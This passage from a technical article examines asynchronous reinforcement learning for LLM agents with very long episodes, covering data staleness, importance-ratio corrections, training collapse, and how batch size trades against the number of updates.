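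In their own experiments, the generators were always slower than the trainer. They trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on software tasks with 64 GPUs for the trainer and 192 for the generators. The trainer could have used 2.75 episodes a second but received 1.95, so it waited 30% of the time. To avoid waiting for stragglers, the system started more episodes than it needed, and when each batch was full it threw away the 60% that were unfinished or had failed. In a run with another open model, GLM-5, the trainer waited 74% of the time because the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, and those groups of attempts added nothing to the updates.

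The best split of GPUs between generation and training depends on the model and the tasks. Fu and colleagues used three-quarters of their GPUs for generation, Lu and colleagues got their best results with 24 of 40, and Piché and colleagues used only 48 of 128. Longer episodes require more GPUs for generation, because the number of episodes running at once must grow in proportion to their length to keep the same completion rate.

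Each running agent also needs at least one sandbox. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 episodes at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour to start. The cause was a cap on their account, which the provider then raised, so 960 is not a technical limit. But the eight-hour example needs more than 25 times as many sandboxes, and each must stay up for the full eight hours of its episode.

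### The bias towards quick tasks

If the trainer uses episodes as they finish, it trains on the short ones first. Suppose half of the tasks take ten minutes and the other half take eight hours. Every episode that finishes in the first eight hours comes from a ten-minute task, so the first few dozen updates train the model only on those tasks. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, warns that the model may also learn a false connection between response length and reward.

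This start-up effect fades if the system keeps starting both kinds of task in equal numbers and never discards any. Once the first long episodes finish, the two kinds reach the trainer equally often, although long episodes occupy about 98% of the places at any moment. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) assumes in its mathematical analysis that no episodes are lost, so delay makes the data older without changing their mix. It excludes systems with time limits or a maximum delay, because such limits can favour short responses.

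Many practical systems exclude slow episodes by discarding unfinished ones when a batch is full or by strictly capping staleness. With an update every ten minutes, INTELLECT-3's eight-version rule would reject every eight-hour episode. The model would keep improving at quick tasks while the generators spent nearly all their time on long episodes that never reached the trainer.

Developers have tried several remedies. AReaL gives priority to the oldest episodes in its buffer. MiniMax's *Forge* keeps episodes in the order in which they started and lets the trainer take any finished episode from a window near the front of the queue. If no episode in the window has finished, the trainer waits, even if quick episodes further back are ready.

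Upstage uses a more elaborate scheme for Solar Open 2. Before the first update, its system generates several batches' worth of episodes so that long ones have time to finish. With eight-hour episodes, this would take at least eight hours, which is less than half a percent of a 90-day run. At each update, the system sorts the finished episodes by length, divides them into as many bins as the batch has places, and takes the stalest episode from each bin. Each batch therefore covers the full range of episode lengths in the buffer.

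Upstage also applies the staleness cap to individual tokens instead of whole episodes. Its system records which model version generated each token and keeps an episode if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh. It then trains only on what follows the stale opening. If sandbox failures spoil some attempts in a group but more than half remain valid, the system copies valid attempts to restore the group's size.

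This avoids discarding long episodes, but when they span many updates, it excludes their early parts from training. In the example, with a cap of eight versions and work spread evenly over the eight hours, only the last 80 minutes of each episode would count as fresh. If the system accepted the episode at all, the model would learn how to finish a long task but get no direct training on how to start one. Avoiding this requires accepting older data or updating less often.

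## How old can the data be before learning suffers?

With plain GRPO at common learning rates, the first signs of harm appear when data are about eight updates old. With better corrections, models have learned well from data 256 updates old. The lag of 48 updates in the eight-hour example falls between these figures, but both come from much shorter episodes. A lag that is harmless at a low learning rate can also ruin training at a high one.

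### Why old episodes mislead

An episode's score shows how well a choice worked for the policy that made it. Suppose an early version of a coding agent fixes bugs by rewriting whole files, which scores above average because its small edits usually break something. Forty-eight updates later, the agent may have learned to make small edits reliably, and they may now be the better choice. Training on the old episodes still pushes it towards rewriting, because the small edits in those episodes usually failed.

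The scores also go out of date. An attempt that stood out in its group when the model solved a task 20% of the time may be ordinary for a model that solves it 60% of the time. Finally, old episodes are full of mistakes that the current model no longer makes and contain few of the situations it now gets into.

### The importance ratio

The standard correction gives each choice in the old data a new weight, the importance ratio:

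ρ = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the policy that produced it)

If the old policy chose a token with probability 0.10 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.15, ρ is 1.5. The token then counts 1.5 times as much, which compensates for the old policy choosing it less often than the current one would.

The ratio for a whole episode is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, show that weighting whole responses in this way removes the bias exactly, provided that nothing clips the ratios and the advantages don't depend on the old policy. (GRPO's advantages do, since they come from the old policy's group averages.)

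The trouble is that small differences multiply. A ratio of 1.001 on every token gives 2.7 over 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 over 10,000. Real ratios scatter on both sides of 1, but the product still becomes wild. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A batch of B episodes with n tokens each is then worth only about

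B · e^(−s²n)

equally weighted episodes. With s = 0.02, which means that ratios typically differ from 1 by about 2%, a batch of 512 episodes is worth 343 at 1,000 tokens and 9 at 10,000. At 100,000 tokens, a single episode carries nearly all the weight.

For this reason GRPO, as most developers use it, gives each token its own ratio and doesn't multiply them. The weights then stay near 1 however long the episode is. But a token's own ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the chance that the current policy would never have reached that point in the episode. This gap matters more as episodes get longer.

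### Clipping and truncation

Even single-token ratios can become extreme, so GRPO also clips them, usually at 0.8 and 1.2. Once the current policy is more than 1.2 times as likely as the old one to choose a token from an above-average attempt, that token stops contributing to the update. The same happens to a token from a below-average attempt once its ratio falls below 0.8. Truncation is gentler because it keeps the token and only caps its weight. In *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026) cap the weight at 2 in their asynchronous GRPO runs.

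Both methods reduce variance but add bias. Variance is how much the update differs from one batch to the next, and it shrinks with larger batches. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, so using larger batches doesn't remove it. A cap stops a few tokens from dominating an update, but it also consistently gives too little weight to the tokens whose probabilities have changed most.

The tokens that the clip removes tend to be important. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined 90 million tokens from a training run on data 256 updates old. The further a token's ratio was from 1, the less certain the model had been about what to write at that point. The clip often removed words such as "First", "simplify", "Thus" and "verify", where a solution tends to take a new direction. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it removed 0.05% of tokens with fresh data and 1.22% with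 stale data.

When Zheng and colleagues turned off the clip, the model learned much faster from stale data, sometimes as fast as from fresh data, but then collapsed. They conclude that old data contains nearly as much information as new data, and that the difficulty is using it safely.

### Lags of up to eight updates

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with different limits on how old the data could be. Older data slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight updates. In unfiltered runs, the generators produced data faster than the trainer could use it, so the queue grew and so did the lag from waiting in it. The lag from generation stayed roughly constant.

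The remedy was to discard surplus episodes, starting with the most outdated. To measure how outdated an episode was, the system counted waiting time in full but gave less weight to lag from generation if the newer policy still assigned similar probabilities to the text. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics competitions at the best checkpoint of the first 300 updates.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, single responses | Qwen3-4B, with a code tool |
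|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, filtered | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Filtering recovered the lost accuracy and kept most of the speed. In a timing test on six GPUs, a synchronous update took 97 seconds, an unfiltered asynchronous update took 26 and a filtered one took 28. Filtering hardly changed the generation lag, which suggests that most of the harm came from data waiting to be used after it was generated. Filtering may not help a developer with eight-hour episodes, because the lag of 48 comes from generation alone.

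Hoy and colleagues controlled the lag more strictly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO to find and buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the lagged runs, every episode after a warm-up was exactly four or eight updates old. Of 128 test tasks, the agent completed 99 after synchronous training, 105 at a lag of four and 92 at a lag of eight. They ran each condition once, and with 128 tasks chance can easily move a count by five, so the drop at eight is only weak evidence of harm. Khatri and colleagues had found lags of four and eight equally good on mathematics. *BAPO* (2025) reports a gradual decline as data get older, with GRPO's choices losing variety faster, the clip removing more tokens and training becoming less stable.

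### When training collapses

Song and colleagues studied how lag and learning rate together determine whether a run fails. They trained Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO with its usual clip and no other correction for old data. The generators received new weights once every S updates, so the lag climbed from 0 to S − 1 and then fell back to 0. The table shows the update at which training collapsed, meaning the average reward dropped abruptly. Learning rates are in millionths.

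| Updates between weight releases (S) | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product of S and the learning rate η. Every run with a product of 1.6 millionths or less was stable, and every run with a product of 3.2 millionths or more collapsed. Further runs at S = 32 narrowed this gap. A run with a learning rate of 0.08 millionths, and so a product of 2.56 millionths, remained stable for about 1,400 updates.

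The product S · η matters because the harm comes from how far the policy has moved, and lag only counts updates. Thirty-two small updates can change a model less than eight large ones. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the error from old data is at most proportional to S · η. To explain the sudden failure, they propose a feedback loop in which the error pushes the model further in the direction it is already moving. They say this explanation still needs direct tests.

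Once a run is past the boundary, the time of collapse depends only on the learning rate. In every Llama run that collapsed, the learning rates of all updates up to the collapse added up to 32 millionths. For Qwen3-8B, which was tested only at S = 16, the sum was 64 millionths. Lowering the learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. The Llama run at S = 32 and η = 0.1 did not collapse until update 320. With an update every ten minutes, that would take more than two days, so a one-day trial would have missed it.

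### Learning from data 256 updates old

Zheng and colleagues' M2PO replaces the fixed clip with a limit on the whole batch. It averages (log ρ)² over the tokens that the fixed clip might remove, and drops the most extreme token repeatedly until the average is no higher than 0.04. A token with a large ratio can stay if most ratios in the batch are close to 1, so M2PO removes far fewer tokens than the fixed clip (0.06% instead of 1.22% for the 32-billion-parameter model).

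Zheng and colleagues tested this by storing each batch of responses and training on it 256 updates later, using each response once. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The "fresh" data were up to three updates old, because each round of generation supplied data for four updates.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
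| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

M2PO also matched training on fresh data on a set of programming problems. Four other methods with looser limits on the ratio, including the one from AReaL, mostly broke down early at this lag. A fifth method stayed stable but lost accuracy.

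This is the best evidence that a lag of 48 need not be a problem, but M2PO did less well when another group tested it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports that, at far shorter lags, M2PO reached 38.8% on single responses and 39.1% on the multi-turn task with the code tool. Uncorrected asynchronous training did worse, but synchronous training reached 41.1% and 45.1%. M2PO fell further behind synchronous training on the multi-turn task, which is more like an agent's work.

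The later paper *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a gain of 1.4 points over M2PO in its more off-policy setting. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the instability of off-policy training to the later parts of low-scoring responses and filters those out. If that is right, long episodes may be especially vulnerable because their later parts are much longer.

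Evolution strategies don't need the ratio because they use only the scores, not the token probabilities. Hoy and colleagues made 16 copies of the WebShop agent with small random changes to the weights, tried each on 16 tasks, and moved the weights towards the changes that scored best. The agent completed 93 of the 128 test tasks with synchronous training and 98 when all scores were eight updates old. When half the scores were fresh and the others up to 128 updates old, it completed 85. But the method damaged other abilities. Accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 80% to 76% with synchronous training and to 67% with the oldest scores, while GRPO left it almost unchanged.

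### One episode per task

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid waiting for a group's slowest attempt by making only one attempt at each task.

Without a group, there is no average to compare a score with, so a second model, the value model, predicts the expected score from each point in the episode. Actions that lead to a better outcome than the value model predicted get a positive advantage. Poor predictions make policy updates noisy, so Hou and colleagues train the value model in advance and then update it twice for every policy update. This approach requires storing and training a second large model.

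They also changed the ratio to use the probabilities that the generators recorded at the time. Different versions of the policy can write different parts of an episode, so recomputing the old probabilities would require keeping all those versions. Their system ignores any token whose ratio is outside a fixed range, which is 0.2 to 4 for coding tasks. This is stricter than the usual clip in one respect, because it removes tokens with extreme ratios whichever way the update would push them.

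In their runs with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, while the new single-episode method trained stably for about 1,000. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the original model solved 23.0% of problems, GRPO with the new masking rule solved 27.0%, and the single-episode method solved 29.8%. GRPO with the masking rule was also stable, so stability seems to come mainly from the mask. Training on single episodes added accuracy, mostly after update 400. The runs compared methods rather than lags, so the results don't show the largest lag that the single-episode method tolerates. But Hou and colleagues also used the method to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, so it works at a much larger scale than in the other tests.

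### OpenAI Five learned from pieces of games

Long episodes were already a problem in 2019, when OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions. In training, the games ran at roughly half speed, so each took about 90 minutes. The optimiser made an update about every two seconds. If it had waited for whole games to finish, the first moves would have been about 2,700 updates old by the time it trained on them.

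The machines playing the games sent off their data every 256 decisions, about once a minute, while the game was still going. The optimiser trained on samples of 16 consecutive decisions, in batches of up to 2.9 million time steps, and released new weights every 32 updates, so most data came from weights one or two versions old. Berner and colleagues report benefits from keeping the delay between playing and learning short.

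They could learn from unfinished games because the game gave frequent rewards, for example for collecting resources, and a value function estimated how well the rest of the game would go. An agent that gets a single score after eight hours has no such intermediate rewards. A value model like that of Hou and colleagues could in principle estimate how well the rest of a task will go, but it has to learn to do so from completed tasks.

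### From minutes to hours

| Experiment | Longest episode | Lag in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 4,096 tokens | up to 31 |
| *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* | 8,192 tokens (20,480 for a larger model) | around 8 or less in the controlled tests |
| Zheng and colleagues | 4,000 to 16,000 tokens | 256 to 259 |
| Hoy and colleagues | 15 turns | up to 8 for GRPO, 128 for evolution strategies |
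| Hou and colleagues | 128,000 tokens, 300 turns | not fixed |

At 50 tokens a second, writing 4,096 tokens takes less than a minute and a half, and writing 16,000 takes about five minutes. The coding agents of Hou and colleagues have episodes that come closest to lasting hours. At the same speed, they would need 43 minutes to write 128,000 tokens, plus the time to run the tools. Zheng and colleagues mention that a run of software tasks with the same agent program, OpenHands, can last more than 100 minutes.

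Holding back short responses for 256 updates reproduces the lag of a long episode but not its length. In an eight-hour episode, an early decision affects everything that follows, including which files exist and which approach the agent is taking. If the current policy would have decided differently, most of the episode takes place in situations that policy would never reach, even if every later token has a ratio close to 1. None of these experiments measures how much this harms learning.

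### What a limit on lag times learning rate would imply

If a limit like the one in the Llama experiments also held for long episodes, more frequent updates would not let the model change any faster. Showing this requires restating the limit in terms of lag. If S is the interval between weight releases, the average lag is (S − 1)/2, or 15.5 at S = 32. The limit on average lag times learning rate, c, therefore lies between 1.24 and 1.55 millionths.

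In an asynchronous run whose episodes keep their starting weights, every episode is k = L/Δ versions old when the trainer uses it. Keeping k · η below c requires

η ≤ c · Δ / L

The run makes T/Δ updates, so its learning rates add up to at most

(T / Δ) · (c · Δ / L) = c · T / L

Updating twice as often doubles the number of updates, but it also doubles the lag, measured in updates, so each update can be at most half as large. The largest usable sum of learning rates therefore doesn't depend on the update interval. This sum roughly limits how far the model can move from its starting point, because the optimiser scales its steps so that each weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate η per update.

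This extrapolates well beyond the experiments, which used small Llama models and short answers. The lag in the experiments also kept returning to zero, whereas in the eight-hour example it would stay at 48.

With 270 feedback cycles and the Llama value of c, the limit on the sum of learning rates over all updates is between 335 and 419 millionths. That may be enough, since the stable Llama run at a learning rate of 0.08 millionths reached a total of only about 112 millionths after 1,400 updates, and by then its accuracy on test problems had levelled off near 50%. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total was 31,200 millionths, from 10,400 updates at a constant learning rate of 3 millionths.

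But DeepSeek-R1-Zero also shows that c varies between models. It made 16 updates on each round of data, so its average lag was 7.5 and its product was 22.5. That is at least 14 times the Llama boundary, yet the model kept improving. If c were 22.5 for a run with eight-hour episodes, the limit would be about 6,100, a fifth of what DeepSeek-R1-Zero used. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's real limit may be higher, since its training never collapsed.

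Corrections seem to raise c as well. With truncated ratios, the WebShop agent of Hoy and colleagues did not collapse in 100 updates at the longest GRPO lag, where the product was 8. M2PO almost certainly reached a much higher product. To stay within the Llama boundary at a lag of 256, it would have needed a learning rate below about 0.006 millionths, more than 150 times lower than the 1 millionth common in these studies. If M2PO's results carried over to long agent episodes, a lag of 48 would hardly restrict the learning rate.

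In-flight updates help less, because they halve an episode's average lag but don't reduce the lag of its first tokens. The limit doubles to 2cT/L if average lag is what matters, but doesn't change if the oldest tokens matter most. The Llama experiments don't show which is true, because average and maximum lag rose together.

A synchronous run that makes several updates on each eight-hour round would face a similar limit. Its lag would climb from zero within each round, as in the Llama experiments, so its learning rates could also total at most about 2cT/L. For a fixed c, the asynchronous run's 12,960 small updates would therefore take the model no further than a few larger updates in each of 270 rounds. The small updates would draw on many more episodes, which would make the direction of movement more accurate, as a larger batch would.

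## Can more parallel episodes replace sequential updates?

More parallel episodes can replace many updates, as long as the current model solves each task at least occasionally. In one set of mathematics runs, larger batches cut the number of updates needed from 200 to 6 while using less than twice as many episodes. But as batches grow, each update saved takes more extra episodes, and every target requires some minimum number of updates, however large the batch.

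### The gradient noise scale

The optimiser's estimate of which direction raises the average score is noisy because it depends on which tasks were in the batch and which attempts happened to succeed. Averaging over more episodes reduces this noise, and using four times as many halves its typical size. With a more accurate estimate, the optimiser can take a larger step without overshooting.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a larger batch helps. Write G for the true direction and V for the variance of an estimate based on one episode, so that a batch of B episodes has variance V/B. In a simplified version of their argument, a step with learning rate η improves the average score by about

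η · |G|² − ½ · η² · h · (|G|² + V/B)

where h measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The first term is the gain from moving uphill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes worse. Choosing the best η for each batch size gives an improvement of

(largest possible improvement) / (1 + N/B), with N = V / |G|²

N is the gradient noise scale, measured in episodes. If N is 1,000, a batch of 100 episodes achieves 9% of the largest possible improvement from one update, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. Increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 episodes makes each update more than five times as useful, but increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 makes each update less than a tenth more useful.

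### Trading episodes for updates

If each update achieves only a fraction 1/(1 + N/B) of the possible improvement, the run needs 1 + N/B times as many updates as it would with an unlimited batch. Let U be the number of updates needed to reach a given score and E the total number of episodes, and let Umin and Emin be the smallest values that each could take. McCandlish and colleagues' trade-off is then

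(U/Umin − 1) · (E/Emin − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is Emin/Umin, the minimum number of episodes divided by the minimum number of updates. At that size, the run needs twice as many of each as its minimum. In theory, the critical batch size is about equal to the noise scale averaged over the run.

Suppose reaching a target takes at least 1,000 updates and at least 1 million episodes, so the critical batch size is 1,000. The last column of the table shows how long each synchronous round could last if the run had to finish in 90 days.

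| Batch size | Updates | Episodes | Longest round in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 65 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million | 118 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million | 128 minutes |

Raising the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 nearly halves the number of updates but takes 5.5 times as many episodes. Another tenfold increase saves only 90 updates. The eight-hour example allows 270 synchronous updates, which is fewer than Umin, so it can't reach this target at any batch size. Running 1,000 rounds of eight hours would take 11 months. If Umin were 200 instead, 270 updates would be enough, but the run would need 3.9 times the minimum number of episodes.

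The formula is an empirical fit. Its derivation assumes a single small step with an ideal learning rate, but a real run takes many steps with imperfect learning rates. McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula by training models at many batch sizes, mostly on image recognition, language and games. It usually fitted the measured curves well, and the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. In reinforcement learning, they measured full curves for seven Atari games but could give only a lower bound for the five-player version of Dota 2, which OpenAI Five played.

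The critical batch size also typically grows by a factor of ten or more over a run, because G shrinks as the model approaches its best performance while the noise stays about the same. A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) reports that adjusting the batch size during training improved results on various Atari games.

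### Critical batch sizes in language models

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with GRPO. Each run used eight attempts per problem and one optimiser step per batch, with the learning rate set in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The table shows what each run needed to reach about 77% on two mathematics competitions. Learning rates are in millionths, and the last column multiplies the learning rate by the number of updates.

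| Episodes per update | Updates | Episodes | Learning rate | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 0.71 | 141 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 1.00 | 120 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 1.41 | 85 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 2.00 | 60 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 2.83 | 42 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 4.00 | 48 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 5.66 | 34 |

Increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 8,192 episodes per update cut the number of updates to an eighth without requiring more episodes in total. Runs with larger batches needed 60% more episodes. On a fixed set of chips, the batch of 8,192 was the fastest at 8.4 hours, compared with 11.9 hours for 1,024 and about 14 hours for the two largest batches. A developer with plenty of chips and eight-hour episodes would care more about the number of updates, and 15 rounds of eight hours take only five days.

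These counts are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, but McCandlish's formula fits them fairly well with minimums of about 3 updates and 98,000 episodes. This implies a critical batch size of about 33,000. The length of the estimated direction gives a second, independent estimate of the critical batch size. If the direction were pure noise, doubling the batch would shrink it to 0.71 of its length. Between the two largest batches it shrank only to 0.82, which implies a noise scale of about 30,000 episodes.

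The learning rate has to rise with the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, the model needed 100 updates instead of 60. Even with higher learning rates, their sum over all updates fell as batches grew, because less of each step went in a wrong direction. A smaller sum would help an asynchronous run in which old data limits it.

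The critical batch size differs between methods and models. Li and colleagues also trained an internal Tencent model with a value model instead of groups of attempts. Learning per episode was about the same for batch sizes from 256 to 2,048 but changed at 4,096.

ScaleRL presents a less favourable picture. Khatri and colleagues fitted their learning curve to runs with three batch sizes.

| Batch size | Fitted ceiling | Compute to reach half of the possible gain |
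|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 GPU-hours |
| 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 GPU-hours |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 GPU-hours |

The ceilings have an error margin of about 0.02, so the two smaller batches are indistinguishable, but the largest one probably did raise the ceiling. It learned more slowly per GPU-hour at first and overtook the smaller batches later. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks also stopped improving early, even while the model was still getting better at held-out problems from the training set. (The batch of 768 counts single attempts. The table of fits lists 2,048 alongside it as if in the same unit, but the text calls it 2,048 prompts.)

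The run with the largest batch made about 7,400 updates in 100,000 GPU-hours, so it reached half of its possible gain after roughly 800 updates. According to the fitted curve, it had made only about 13% of the possible gain after 270 updates. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' 15 updates unless the two runs needed very different amounts of improvement. Li and colleagues used about 123,000 episodes, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 5.3 million. Khatri and colleagues' standard learning rate was also only 0.5 millionths, and larger steps might have saved many updates. A small minimum number of updates for reaching one score is therefore weak evidence about how many a whole frontier run needs.

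### Noise in longer episodes

McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to be larger for tasks with long episodes and rare rewards, because a single score reinforces or discourages every action in the episode, including the ones that made no difference. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), Wei, Pu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an upper bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions. They also lengthened episodes 40-fold in simulated control tasks, from 5 actions to 200. The noise scale rose from 13 to 533 episodes for a swinging pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot.

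A large noise scale means that extra chips remain useful up to larger batches, but it doesn't reduce the minimum number of updates. The noise scale only predicts Emin/Umin, the ratio of the minimum number of episodes to the minimum number of updates. That ratio can be large because the task needs many episodes, even if it also needs many updates.

A value model can supply some of the accuracy that would otherwise require more episodes. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on computer terminal tasks, with up to 64 turns per episode and 200 updates in every run. With 128 or 512 episodes per update, agents trained with a value model scored up to 5.9 points higher than those trained with GRPO. With 2,048 episodes per update, the two methods scored equally well. Training with a value model and 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the compute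 (91 GPU-hours instead of 342).

These are estimates from one training run per setting, and they leave out the cost of the sandboxes. The value model also saw the grading tests, which the agent did not. If training relies too heavily on a value model's predictions, errors in those predictions bias the updates, and larger batches can't remove that bias. In the mathematics experiments, GRPO overtook the version that relied most on the predictions once batches reached 1,024 episodes.

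### Dividing a budget between attempts and updates

A larger batch can contain more problems or more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed number of episodes C among the number of problems per batch P, the number of attempts at each problem n, and the number of updates M:

C = P · n · M

The experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time, and the hard set had 5,000 that it initially solved at most 6% of the time. The experiments covered batches of 32 to 1,024 problems with 8 to 2,048 attempts at each, up to a cap on the total batch size. Each batch contained fresh data from the current policy.

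The best number of attempts per problem rose with the total budget and then levelled off, following an S-shaped curve on logarithmic scales that was nearly straight over much of its range. Runs with few attempts improved quickly but stopped improving early. With 32 problems per batch on the easy set, the best number levelled off at 512 attempts, or 16,384 episodes per update, and 2,048 attempts gave no further benefit. On the hard set it levelled off at a smaller number, and 512 attempts gave worse final results.

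The number of problems per batch mattered less than the number of attempts per problem (n). Changing the number of problems moved the validation score by 1.9% on the easy set and 2.2% on the hard set, while changing n moved it by 9.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend choosing n according to the budget, using the fewest problems that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates. If the total batch size is fixed, they favour more problems for short runs and more attempts per problem for long ones, though this rule was less reliable on the hard set. Khatri and colleagues, however, found that the split between problems and attempts made little difference within a narrower range of 8 to 32 attempts.

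The extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems, which it more often solved in all four test attempts. On hard problems, they mainly increased the number it could solve at least once in four attempts. The gain came from training on more attempts, and more accurate group averages contributed little. When Cheng and colleagues calculated the average from 256 attempts but trained on only 64 of them, the model did about as well as when they used 64 for both.

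They also analysed a simplified model with a single problem. After M updates with n attempts each, the remaining error is at most proportional to

a / (n · M) + b / M

where a and b are constants and b is much smaller than a. More attempts shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. To bring this expression down to a level ε, a run needs M = b/ε + a/(n · ε) updates. This has the same form as McCandlish's trade-off, with b/ε as the minimum number of updates.

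By this analysis, more updates are better than more attempts at each problem when the number of episodes is fixed, but in the experiments with large budgets, more attempts worked better. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Even on the easy set, by the end of training the model could no longer solve some problems that it had sometimes solved before. Making more attempts at each problem spread the improvement more evenly.

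The value at which n levels off is the best one for a fixed number of episodes, where more attempts mean fewer updates. A developer with spare chips and eight-hour episodes is limited by time instead, and could increase n without giving up any updates, so would probably want to go further. The supply of problems would still limit n: with only 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts levelled off at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. All of these experiments used single responses, so it is unknown how far the numbers apply to long agent tasks.

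### Tasks the current policy never solves

GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, so a larger batch helps only if it makes at least one success likely. If the model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, 512 attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. If it solves the task once in a million attempts, 512 attempts give a chance of about one in 2,000, and a 50% chance requires nearly 700,000 attempts. If updates on other tasks first raise the success rate to 1%, a 50% chance requires only 69 attempts.

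Suppose that a programming task has three stages, each of which the agent can start only after finishing the one before. If the agent succeeds at each stage 1% of the time, it finishes the whole task once in a million attempts. If the developer also rewards partial progress, a few hundred attempts are enough to produce some successes at the first stage. Once the agent has learned that stage, a few hundred more produce successes at the second, and then at the third. This takes far fewer episodes, but the rounds of learning have to follow one another. (Theorems on rounds of data collection deal with this kind of dependence more generally.)

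A model that fails a task in a limited number of attempts may still be able to solve it. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, a model will fail 128 times in a row more than half of the time. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts before training. Making more attempts increased the number of these problems it could sometimes solve, but very large numbers of attempts made it less reliable on them and lowered its average score.

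Cheng and colleagues suggest that, on the hard set, very large groups waste attempts on problems the model still can't solve, while smaller groups leave more updates for problems it has begun to solve. They write on the study's web page that harder problems need "a critical mass of sequential updates". Li and colleagues did not face this difficulty because they had removed problems that the model always or never solved, so their low update counts are poor evidence about tasks that a model must first learn to attempt.

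### Several optimiser steps on one round of data

A developer who can collect far more episodes than the critical batch size can split them into several batches and make an update on each, as DeepSeek did with its rounds of 8,192. In the worked example, reaching the target takes 2,000 updates with batches of 1,000. If each of the 270 rounds produced 8,000 episodes, eight updates per round would give 2,160 in total. That would be enough if the later updates in each round, which use data up to seven updates old, improved the model as much as updates on fresh data would.

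*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) gives a rule for the Adam optimiser, which is to divide the learning rate by √c when dividing the batch size by c. The rule works only if the original batch is small enough. If one batch were split into eight, each step would have 0.35 times the original learning rate, so the eight steps together could move the weights up to 2.8 times as far as the single step. The optimiser would also compute each step at the updated weights, so later steps could correct earlier ones.

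The data age with each step, which limits how many steps are useful and is why Piché and colleagues stopped at 32 per round. At the boundary Song and colleagues found for small Llama models, eight steps would need a learning rate of at most about 0.3 to 0.4 millionths. Within the limit, extra steps can do little harm. When Khatri and colleagues changed their complete recipe from continuous updates to eight steps per round, the performance ceiling stayed within their error margin, and the main effect was lower efficiency.

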